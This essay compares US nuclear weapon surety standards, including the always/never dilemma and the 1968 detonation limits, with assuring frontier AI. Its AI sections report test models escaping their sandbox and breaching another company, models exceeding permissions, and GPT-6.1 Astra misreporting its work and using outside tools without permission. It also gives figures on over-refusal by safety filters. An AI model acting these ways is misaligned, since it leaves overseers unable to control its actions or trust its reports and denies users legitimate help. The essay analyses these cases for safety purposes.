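# Nuclear Weapon Surety as a Model for Assuring High-Consequence AI

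## What nuclear surety is and why it is proposed for AI

Nuclear surety is the United States government's term for the combined safety, security and positive control of its nuclear weapons. It rests on the requirement that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the President orders it and never detonate at any other time or for any other reason. People in the field call this the always/never rule. The rule applies to the weapon, its components, the information about it and the people who handle it, from the earliest design work to retirement.

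Nuclear surety is proposed as a model for AI because some AI researchers and officials think the most capable AI systems could cause harm on a scale that nobody could accept even once. Nuclear weapons are the best-known technology that governments already treat as that dangerous. Their safety record is another reason for the proposal. Weaver's *One in a Million Given the Accident* reports that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident or without authority, despite numerous accidents and close calls. This record is only weak evidence that the safeguards are excellent, because mediocre safeguards could have produced it with some luck.

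### Safety, security and control

American nuclear specialists have no universally accepted definition of nuclear surety, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on the weapons stockpile. The chapter uses the three parts named above, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) uses nearly the same three.

Safety means preventing a nuclear detonation through accident, error or natural event. A nuclear detonation, for this purpose, is a release of nuclear energy greater than the explosion of four pounds of TNT. A bomb whose conventional explosive goes off in a crash has therefore not failed this test, provided the nuclear material adds next to nothing to the blast. (Limiting the spread of plutonium in such a crash is a separate aim of the same safety work.)

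Security means keeping unauthorised people away from the weapon through guards, barriers, sensors and staff screening. If those measures fail, the standing instruction is to do whatever is necessary to regain control immediately. Positive control, which official documents often call use control, covers the design features, such as coded locks, and the procedures that let authorised people use the weapon and prevent anyone else from doing so.

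The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) turns these aims into four standards. A weapon that is jettisoned or involved in an accident must produce no nuclear yield. Nobody may deliberately arm or launch a weapon without orders from competent authority. No weapon may be armed or launched inadvertently, in ordinary conditions or in a credible accident. Nobody may gain physical or digital access that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorised arming. According to *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and officials revised them because modernised weapons increasingly depend on digital technology.

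The same 2024 instruction requires officials who are settling a question about safety, security or control to consider the effect on the other two. An extra lock, for example, improves control but adds a component that could malfunction in a fire.

### Normal and abnormal environments

The rules for weapon safety sort circumstances into two classes, normal and abnormal environments. A normal environment is the expected range of conditions in storage, transport and use. Examples in the Department of Defense handbook include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, a force of ten times gravity at missile launch, and the jolt when a container falls up to two inches. An abnormal environment is a credible accident or other unusual event, such as an aircraft or vehicle crash, a lightning strike, a fire aboard ship, or a hit from a bullet or missile fragment.

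A nuclear weapon must be safe and reliable in a normal environment, but in an abnormal one, such as an aircraft fire, it only has to stay safe, even if it no longer works. The United States requires the probability of a detonation that nobody ordered to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per accident.

Reliability and safety are thus separate properties, and a weapon can have one without the other. Reliability is the probability that the weapon performs as its designers and the military intended, while safety concerns how it fails. Safety has to hold with or without human intervention, so designers rely mostly on passive features, such as a part that fails harmlessly in heat, and much less on active systems that need power or an alert crew. A long run of successful tests would show that a weapon works but would provide very little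 evidence about whether it would stay inert in a plane crash.

### Why two agencies judge each weapon

Two departments are responsible for nuclear surety. The Department of Defense, which recent orders call the Department of War, has custody of a weapon for most of its life, so it guards and maintains the weapon and would be the one to use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds weapons, develops surety technology, transports weapons to and from the military and eventually dismantles them. The two departments share some duties, including accident response and the connection between a weapon and the aircraft or missile that carries it.

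Each department must form its own judgment of a weapon's surety. A memorandum that the two secretaries signed in 1983 provided the basis for this requirement and tied it to both departments' obligation to protect public health and safety. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) goes a little further by describing dual-agency risk acceptance, which means that the two departments share responsibility for whatever risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

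Another reason for dividing the work, though this is an inference, may be that each side has an interest that could bias its judgment, and each knows things about the weapon that the other does not. The military wants a weapon that works when it is used and does not hinder its crews, while the weapon laboratories have their own design to defend. Disagreements can be escalated. Under an earlier version of the interface order (Department of Energy, 2009), a dispute went from staff in both departments to the head of the NNSA, and then to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments.

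### Frontier AI and the safety case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions in medicine or law and carry out long tasks on a computer. The way they are built matters a great deal for surety. An engineer can in principle trace a fault in an ordinary program to the line of code that caused it, but developers don't write a frontier model's behaviour line by line. They start with a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. They run it on enormous amounts of text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the next predictions less wrong. Further training favours the answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trillion-parameter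 network trained first on web text and then on human feedback.

A trained AI model can be very capable, but no identifiable part of it corresponds to an instruction such as "refuse to help with weapons". A researcher can have all of its parameters and still not know what it will do with an unfamiliar request. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) connects this "black-box" quality with the difficulty of anticipating failures or learning from them. The paper adds that a more powerful model may have dangerous abilities that its developers would not have predicted from the previous version. Developers therefore rely on testing. They give the model large sets of questions and tasks, ask specialists to try to misuse it, and count how often it goes wrong. These tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, because there are too many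 to test them all.

Bomb designers, by contrast, know what every safety component is for and chose the one signal pattern that opens each safety switch, but they cannot stage enough plane crashes to measure a one-in-a-million probability.

In both fields, someone has to explain how they know a system is safe. Engineers use the term assurance for justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. Test results alone are not enough, because someone must still explain why they bear on that requirement. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and scope (the conditions under which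 the argument holds). The process starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The developer usually writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether to go ahead.

Safety cases developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance had meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s persuaded many people that a firm could follow the rules without thinking hard about its hazards. Critics say safety cases can give false comfort because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that the AI safety field has taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming"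 and stripped them of their meaning, so that they lend authority to unverified claims. If that is right, calling a document a safety case is no evidence that a system is safe, and readers have to assess the argument itself.

The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2024 relies on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Designers of nuclear weapons cannot make that argument about a hydrogen bomb, so their whole case has to rest on safeguards. Buhl and colleagues expect that as models' dangerous abilities grow, AI safety cases will also rest on safeguards, or on evidence that a model will not use those abilities, and they say that nobody yet knows how to assure such systems reliably. Nuclear weapon surety is a worked example of assuring a device that is clearly capable of great harm, which is probably a better reason for AI developers to study it than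 the general similarity in stakes.

The analogy is weaker on scope. A weapon's official documents list the temperatures, shocks and accidents it must withstand, but the model in Buhl and colleagues' illustration is open to anyone with a free online account, and users can ask it anything. Attempts to trick the model into misbehaving are hostile but also routine, so it is not obvious whether they count as a normal or an abnormal environment.

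### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear history

Scholars have often drawn on nuclear precedents for AI, but seldom on weapon surety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain. Some examine the 1940s, when spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed. Others adapt deterrence theory. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, supposes that rival powers could attack each other's AI infrastructure, and that this threat would discourage them from racing for dominance. A third group covers treaties and institutions, with much of it on whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and whether governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium. The most recent studies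 address domestic safety regulation and draw lessons from nuclear power as well as aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance.

Weapon surety gets little attention, though it comes up in Hatz's account of a 2024 study by Ding on how the United States did or did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz suggests that Ding's findings bear on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A permissive action link is the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Even writers who start with a nuclear weapon tend to draw their lessons from other fields. Ee and colleagues open their case for layered AI safeguards with the bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, when a single remaining safety mechanism stopped one of its bombs from detonating. They name the modern American approach to detonation safety but take most of their practical advice from cybersecurity.

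Surety differs from reactor safety and arms control, which are both better known. A power reactor runs for long periods, and its operators must keep a continuous process within limits and contain what escapes if they fail. A weapon's designers must prevent it from detonating during decades of storage, yet ensure that it detonates without fail when ordered. Arms control deals with which weapons states may hold and how others can check, so a country could comply with every treaty it has signed and still own bombs that would detonate in a fire.

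*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) had already applied the word "surety" to AI, but in a broader sense that covered any method of gaining confidence in a system. It compared industries by the size of their worst single failure. Carmakers can recall a defective model and pay damages. Nuclear power companies estimate the likelihood of failures before a plant starts up, because they cannot wait for an accident. The military takes an intermediate approach with conventional weapons, looking for faults before fielding a weapon and then introducing it in stages.

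Critics of the nuclear analogy can point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it consists largely of software that is easy to copy and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss the comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that they found it informative but incomplete and doubted whether a body like the IAEA would suit AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics, and treats the opacity of AI models as a reason to require safety cases and outside audits.

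Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. Nuclear history provides concepts and warnings from plans that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of most of the literature in the review, but it is weaker for surety, which consists largely of engineering and working procedures. A theory of deterrence can sharpen someone's thinking about AI even where the two cases differ, but a safety switch that depends on knowing exactly which signal will open it is useless in a system where nobody can specify that signal. Each part of surety therefore has to be justified separately, by showing that it does the same job in an AI system as in a weapon.

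Why does the United States hold nuclear weapons to this standard and every other weapon, including those that choose their own targets, to a much lower one? And which parts of the standard could still work in a system that its makers trained rather than built to a specification?

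## The conflict between always and never

The two halves of the always/never requirement conflict. Any part that can stop a detonation nobody ordered can also, if it sticks or breaks, stop one the President ordered. In Weaver's account, each feature designers add to prevent accidental or unauthorised use is one more part that could fail and make the weapon a dud.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave the problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma, and analysed it in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). He applied it to the whole command system as well as the hardware. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Feaver gave the example of a president who authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. This would prevent an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leaders, but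 it would make a confused officer more likely to fire without a valid order.

Feaver also explained that "always" matters because a rival has a reason to strike early in a crisis if it believes a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable. He therefore distinguished a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", leaving the country unable to respond. Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear accidents, thought that no organisation could meet the demands of both "always" and "never". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible".

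### What one extra switch costs

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose a weapon works 98% of the time when someone properly orders its use, and stray electricity reaches the firing circuit in one accident in a thousand. An engineer then adds a safety switch in series, so the current has to pass through it. The switch fails to close when it should 0.5% of the time, and it lets stray electricity through one time in a thousand.

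The weapon's reliability is now 0.98 × 0.995, or about 97.5%. Out of a thousand weapons, about five more would be duds. The chance that an accident arms the weapon falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, if the switch fails independently of everything else. The table extends the example to other arrangements under the same assumption. Switches in parallel give the current more than one path.

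| Arrangement | Works when ordered | Accidents that arm the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 98.0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One switch | 97.5% | 1 in 1 million |
| Two in series | 97.0% | 1 in 1 billion |
| Two in parallel | 98.0% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Two parallel paths, each with two switches in series | 98.0% | 1 in 500 million |

With four switches, the designer recovers nearly all of the lost reliability and keeps most of the added safety. The conflict therefore holds for any single part, but designers can ease it across a whole design by accepting more weight, bulk, cost and complexity. As Weaver notes, the added complexity makes it harder to keep the failures of different parts independent.

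According to the Department of Defense handbook, some nuclear weapons cannot use the type of explosive that best resists shock and heat, because it is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind. Designers weigh safety features like this against performance, so not every type of warhead has all of them, but every type must meet the same numerical safety limits.

The switch in the example is well worth including, because it improves safety a thousandfold and lowers reliability by only half a percentage point. Real designs can achieve similar results because designers choose an opening signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. But a modern safety switch locks in the safe position when it receives a wrong pattern, so a garbled version of a genuine order would presumably disable the weapon too.

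### How the United States settled it

For much of the Cold War, "always" tended to take priority over "never." Early atomic bombs had removable cores, and crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so an accident while the two were apart could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside. These were quicker to use, and crews no longer had to handle the cores, but safety now depended on switches and other components.

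Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that led much of the work on weapon safety, then pressed for environmental sensing devices on ballistic missile warheads. Such a device blocks arming until it detects the physical conditions of flight, such as a certain acceleration, which a warhead in a depot would never experience. Weaver, drawing on Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, reports that the Army resisted, arguing that an additional switch would hurt reliability. As the worked example shows, this was correct in principle, but whether it mattered depended on how often the switch would fail. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that American weapons carry these devices, so the Army did not prevail in the long run.

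Overconfidence also slowed safety work. Officials could point to the clean record and argue that existing practice was good enough, and some told the public that an accidental explosion was too unlikely to consider. The drawbacks of safety devices were also easier to see than the benefits (this is an inference, not a finding of Weaver's). Routine tests reveal an unreliable switch, but nobody can point to the accidental explosion that a good switch prevented.

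The longest delay was in adopting Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), the design approach that shields a weapon's firing parts from stray energy and makes them fail harmlessly in an accident. Almost every weapon in the 1970s stockpile needed some alteration to meet it fully. Both the Department of Defense and the weapon laboratories were reluctant to undertake such a drastic and expensive refit. They mostly introduced ENDS one weapon type at a time, as new designs entered the stockpile and old ones were retired or modernised. According to figures that Weaver takes from a congressional panel, only about half the stockpile had ENDS in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it.

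Cost and disruption seem to have mattered here at least as much as any loss of reliability. The government kept the older weapons in service rather than withdrawing them until they met the new standard, accepting a higher risk of accident to keep them available against the Soviet Union. Cost still limits designers. The B61-12, a recently modernised bomb, received new safety switches, but officials set aside more ambitious proposals because they would have been expensive and slow to develop.

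Feaver concluded that there is no single best balance between "always" and "never", because the right one changes with technology and with the threats a country faces. He also warned that strict controls can backfire. When senior commanders impose rules that make it hard for their subordinates to do their jobs, the subordinates find workarounds that the commanders may not know about or understand. A safeguard that makes authorized use too difficult can therefore also fail to prevent accidental or unauthorized use.

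### Usefulness and refusal in AI models

For an AI model, "always" means that it is available and useful, answering legitimate questions and finishing the work it takes on. "Never" becomes a long list of forbidden outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a leading model, has separate tests for many kinds of failure. These failures include complying with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in other material, deceiving users about programming work, ignoring warnings, and communicating with other AI systems when nobody intended it.

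Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. In effect, the model or filter estimates how dangerous a request is and refuses above some threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people send a model a million requests and 100 of them are harmful. At a lenient setting, the filter stops 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the legitimate ones, or about 1,000. At a stricter setting, it stops 99 but wrongly refuses 1%, or about 10,000, so stopping nine more harmful requests means refusing about 9,000 more legitimate ones.

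This tradeoff is much worse than the one the weapon designer made by adding the extra switch. Harmful requests are rare, and many closely resemble legitimate ones. A security engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same sentence, so no filter setting can separate them by the words alone. People whom the filter wrongly refuses can work around it by rephrasing the question or taking it to another company's model with weaker safeguards.

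OpenAI has responded partly by applying different restrictions to different users. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily, and across a broader range of dual-use subjects (those with both harmless and harmful applications), when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also planned to give a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and to extend defensive use later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Until then, some defenders who could have used those abilities well would not have them.

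The conflict takes a different form when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

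The 0% could mean little on its own, because a model that gave up on every hard task would also achieve it. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a set of computer tasks, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. If these company figures are right, the newer model was both more restrained and more useful. Better training can therefore ease the conflict, much as extra switches do in the table. However, the next model did not keep both gains, so better training does not guarantee that they will last.

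### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing hard tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

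Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that "there's a trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to stop trying when a task becomes difficult. Weapon designers face a similar choice. Persistence makes an agent useful, but GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less lazy than earlier models, was also more prone to exceed its permission. A rule that the agent must ask before each risky step works like a switch in series, since the task stops whenever the user is not there to answer.

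This time OpenAI put "never" ahead of "always", at some commercial loss, because the announcement came a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it had often launched products. The Mint report calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The loss was limited, however, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and the delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, having only recently resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off.

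The replacement had some similar faults. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. This resembles the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1, although it may have been milder. OpenAI also found that the new model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted the point at which the model refuses high-risk requests.

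In practice, "never" for this kind of behaviour means rarely enough for the company to accept. Nuclear weapons also have a limit above zero, set at one in a million per accident. But the government sets that limit before anyone designs the weapon, whereas Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra largely by comparing the model with its predecessor.

### One forbidden event and many

A nuclear weapon has one forbidden event, a detonation that nobody ordered, and it is safe when idle. A bomb in a storage vault already does most of its job, which is to deter an attack, and on almost every day nobody wants it to do anything else. Its designers can therefore block detonation by default. An extra switch reduces the chance of an accident every day, and the chance that the switch will fail to close matters only if someone orders the weapon's use.

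A general-purpose AI model has no comparable state. It is useful only while it is running, so a developer cannot switch it off without losing the product. Wanted and unwanted requests reach it constantly, and each mistaken refusal immediately denies a user legitimate help. Developers also run models that they withhold from the public, and many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

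Whether an action is forbidden also depends on context. Connecting to an outside service is part of an agent's job if the user has told it to use that service, but the same connection, made with the same commands, may be a breach if the user has not. Weapon designers met a small version of this problem with environmental sensing devices, because a bomb that falls out of an aircraft by accident moves much like one the crew drops on purpose. They therefore also required a coded signal that is not stored in the weapon and that a person has to enter.

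AI developers can copy part of that answer by reserving some abilities for approved users, but not all of it, because people usually authorise an agent's task in a few sentences of ordinary language. Those sentences rarely mention every tool or website the agent might try, so the model has to interpret what they allow. The component whose behaviour is in doubt therefore also judges whether an action is authorised.

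## Where the one-in-a-billion limit came from

The one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits on accidental nuclear detonation date from 1968. No switch is perfect, so a limit of zero would have been useless to designers, and someone had to choose an acceptable probability. The military had been working on that since at least 1955. Its first attempt started from the earthquakes, floods and tornadoes that Americans already faced.

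### The natural-disaster method

In June 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development completed a study called *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. Martin Hellman of Stanford University wrote in a post for the Federation of American Scientists that no copy appears to be available. The study's method survives in the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), which Eric Schlosser obtained through a freedom of information request. Writers often call the 1957 report the Sandia report, but it came from a military body at Sandia Base in New Mexico, not from the weapons laboratory of the same name. According to a note at the front, the commander had not approved the report's conclusions and was publishing it only to stimulate ideas.

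The Army analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and converted each into the nuclear explosion that would have done similar damage, measured by deaths and lost property. They drew a curve showing how often disasters of each size occurred. They reasoned that the country had survived these disasters, so it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. They proposed allowing roughly the actual disaster rate in wartime and about a tenth of it in peacetime.

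The released scan is barely legible in places, but Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, transcribed the peacetime rates. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton that of a million tons.)

| Size of explosion | Accidents allowed per year | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1–10 megatons | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
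| 100–1,000 kilotons | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |
| 10–100 kilotons | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 1–10 kilotons | 0.008 | 125 years |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 0.05 | 20 years |

Each rate covers all the weapons in its row combined. Together, the rates would allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, most likely a small one.

Hellman worked out a rule that roughly reproduces the table. The area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a tenth of the energy does about 4.6 times less damage, and the rule allows it to go off about 4.6 times as often. The published figures fit this rule to within a factor of just over two.

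### Where the later accounts go wrong

Most people who know of the 1955 study know it from Schlosser's *Command and Control*. He wrote that the Army would accept a one in 100,000 chance per year of a hydrogen bomb detonating, and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. Hellman traced the first figure to the study's row for explosions over ten megatons and the second to its row for one to ten kilotons. The terms "hydrogen bomb" and "atomic bomb" are therefore imprecise, since many hydrogen bombs are smaller than ten megatons, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, at about 15 kilotons, belongs in the row with a limit of one accident in 500 years.

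Schlosser also wrote that the Army would permit accidental explosions as often as equally destructive natural disasters occurred. That describes the wartime rates, but the figures he quoted are the peacetime ones, which were about ten times stricter.

The same tenfold difference may explain why Hellman's estimate of the deaths from a single bomb came out so high. He assumed that the Army meant to allow as many deaths per year from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters, which he put at about 500. Dividing 500 by one in 100,000 gives 50 million deaths from one bomb, about a third of the American population at the time. Hellman thought this ridiculous and suspected sloppy work. But if the peacetime rates are a tenth of the disaster rate, the implied toll falls to 5 million. It would probably fall further, because the Army matched accidents to disasters of the same size, so the largest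 bombs should account for only part of the 500 deaths. Nobody can confirm this without the 1955 study. No American disaster in those fifty years came near the size of a ten-megaton explosion, so the top of the table must have been an extrapolation.

### From a national rate to a limit for each weapon

A designer cannot do much with a rate for the whole country. The 1957 analysts therefore turned the Army's rates into a probability for each weapon:

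P = A × L / N

Here A is the acceptable number of accidents per year, L is the weapon's life in years and N is the number of such weapons. They assumed a ten-year life and a hypothetical early-1960s stockpile, whose size the censors removed. For an invented stockpile of 1,000 bombs of more than ten megatons, the limit would be 0.00001 × 10 / 1,000, or one in 10 million per bomb.

The analysts then checked what these limits would mean over ten years. For weapons above 100 kilotons, the chance of a decade without an accident was at least 99%. For weapons below one kiloton, it was only 60%. They considered that too low and tightened the limit, using their own judgment instead of the disaster curve.

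They proposed a goal of keeping the risk below one in 10 million per weapon over its whole time in the stockpile. This included risk from every cause, such as broken components, human error, transport accidents and sabotage. If meeting the goal would make a weapon militarily unusable, looser maximums would apply. A weapon ready for use, on an aircraft or a launcher, could have a risk of up to one in 50,000 if its yield was above ten kilotons, and up to one in 10,000 if it was below.

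Weaver, following Schlosser, reports much higher figures for weapons loaded on planes, with a one in five chance per decade of a hydrogen bomb going off and a 100% chance for an atomic bomb. These figures seem to come from an intermediate step in the 1957 calculation, where ready weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons had an 18% chance of an accident in a decade and those below one kiloton were almost certain to have one. The analysts rejected the values for the smaller weapons and tightened them, but their final limits still left a 22% chance of an accident within ten years among ready weapons of one to ten kilotons. The secondary accounts have the wrong numbers, but they are right that the proposed limits were lax for weapons on alert.

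The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project analysts also doubted the comparison itself. They wrote that people tend to regard an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists. Converting disasters into kilotons did not account for this difference. The objection is serious because the damage a country has endured from nature is not a measure of what it would accept from its own government, which is what the military needed to know.

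### One in a million of what?

The 1957 analysts also surveyed the official requirements for individual weapons, known as military characteristics. They found that the limit for a weapon in storage varied from one in 100,000 to one in a million, with no immediate explanation. The documents defined the conditions of storage and handling inconsistently, and several left out human error.

By the mid-1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, points out in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001) that this number had no unit. It could have meant one in a million per weapon or for the whole stockpile, and per year or over a lifetime.

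The sentence can fairly be read in three ways, which give very different national risks for a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, the round number Stevens uses. If the limit applied to the stockpile as a whole, the national risk was one in a million. If it applied to each weapon over its life, the risk was one in 100. If it applied to each weapon every year, and weapons stayed in service for 20 years, the risk was nearly one in five.

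There was also confusion over accidents. According to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation given that an accident had happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident itself. Suppose that one weapon in a thousand is in a serious accident during its life, and that a weapon in such an accident has a one in a thousand chance of detonating. The first method gives one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the limit, while the second gives one in a million, which meets it.

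Carl Walske took this up in 1967. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the weapons. In Stevens's account, Walske worried that someone could plausibly read the requirement as accepting a national risk of one in 100, which was politically out of the question. Sandia's staff told him that they had always intended one in a million per accident, with one weapon involved. Walske suggested a separate limit for everyday conditions, and the discussion settled on one in a billion. Multiplied by 10,000 weapons, that gave a national risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens describes as "probably an acceptable level of risk". (The United States actually had about 30,000 weapons at the time, so the risk would have been three times higher.)

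Walske sent the new standards to the Commission on 14 March 1968, less than two months after a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) presents the standards as a reaction to Thule and earlier accidents. Thule may have hastened the letter, but according to Stevens's dates, the discussions had begun before the crash. Setting a limit that assumed an accident was not entirely new, since one of the draft requirements in the 1957 survey had capped the chance of a nuclear detonation in a fire at one in a million.

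### The three limits

Walske's two limits, now called the Walske criteria, sit alongside a third for one-point safety. Weaver describes all three as essentially unchanged in 2014.

| Limit | When it applies | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | Before the pre-arm signal (bombs) or before launch (missile warheads) | 1 in 1 billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environments | Before the same signal or event | 1 in 1 million per weapon, per exposure or accident |
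| One-point safety | The high explosive has gone off at any one point | 1 in 1 million per such event |

The firing system must receive the pre-arm signal before the final steps of arming can take place. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) sets out looser limits for after that signal. Between launch and the final arming signal, a missile warhead may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of detonating early. For a bomb that has received the pre-arm signal, the chance of a detonation that endangers the aircraft may be at most one in 1,000.

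The first two limits cover only detonations caused by malfunctioning components in a weapon that has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. A detonation counts as nuclear if its nuclear yield exceeds the usual threshold, the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

One-point safety addresses a different way an accident could cause a nuclear explosion. Every weapon contains conventional high explosive, which a crash, fire or bullet could set off at a single spot without the firing circuit. If that happens, the nuclear material must add almost nothing to the blast. The 1996 standards require the design of the nuclear system itself to ensure this, without relying on a separate safety device. The requirement has become much stricter since the 1957 survey, in which one set of military characteristics required only a 99% probability of no nuclear contribution.

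### What the limits allow across a stockpile

The limits apply to each weapon rather than to the whole stockpile. For 5,000 weapons, the normal-environment limit of one in a billion allows a total chance of about five in a million over the stockpile's lifetime. If weapons last 30 years, that is about one in 6 million per year.

For accidents, the total risk depends on how many weapons are exposed. The Department of Defense's official list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. Wolfgang gives the number of weapons for four of the worst: two at Goldsboro, five at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, four at Palomares in Spain and four at Thule. If each of those 15 weapons had exactly met Walske's accident limit, the combined chance of a nuclear detonation would have been about 15 in a million. If all 32 accidents had involved four weapons each, which is only a guess, the total would be 128 in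 a million, or about one in 8,000. Some of the early accidents carried no such risk, because the nuclear core was not in the weapon.

A much larger figure is also possible. A study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and March 1968. At a risk of one in a million each, the total risk is about one in 830. But many of these events were minor, such as a warhead falling a few feet off a truck, and perhaps should not count as abnormal environments.

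The accident limit therefore matters far more than the one-in-a-billion limit. Together, the two limits would have allowed the five weapons in the Bunker Hill accident alone to pose as much risk as 5,000 weapons in a lifetime of ordinary storage and handling. But the weapons in those accidents predated the Walske criteria, and their true risk may have been much higher.

Walske's wording also doesn't limit the number of accidents. A weapon designer can't decide how often bombers fly with live weapons, so it makes sense to judge the design assuming an accident has happened. But a country could double its accidents, and so roughly double its risk, while every weapon still met the standard. The Department of Defense considers accident frequency separately, in risk assessments used to find ways to reduce the danger from a particular activity.

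### What falls outside the limits

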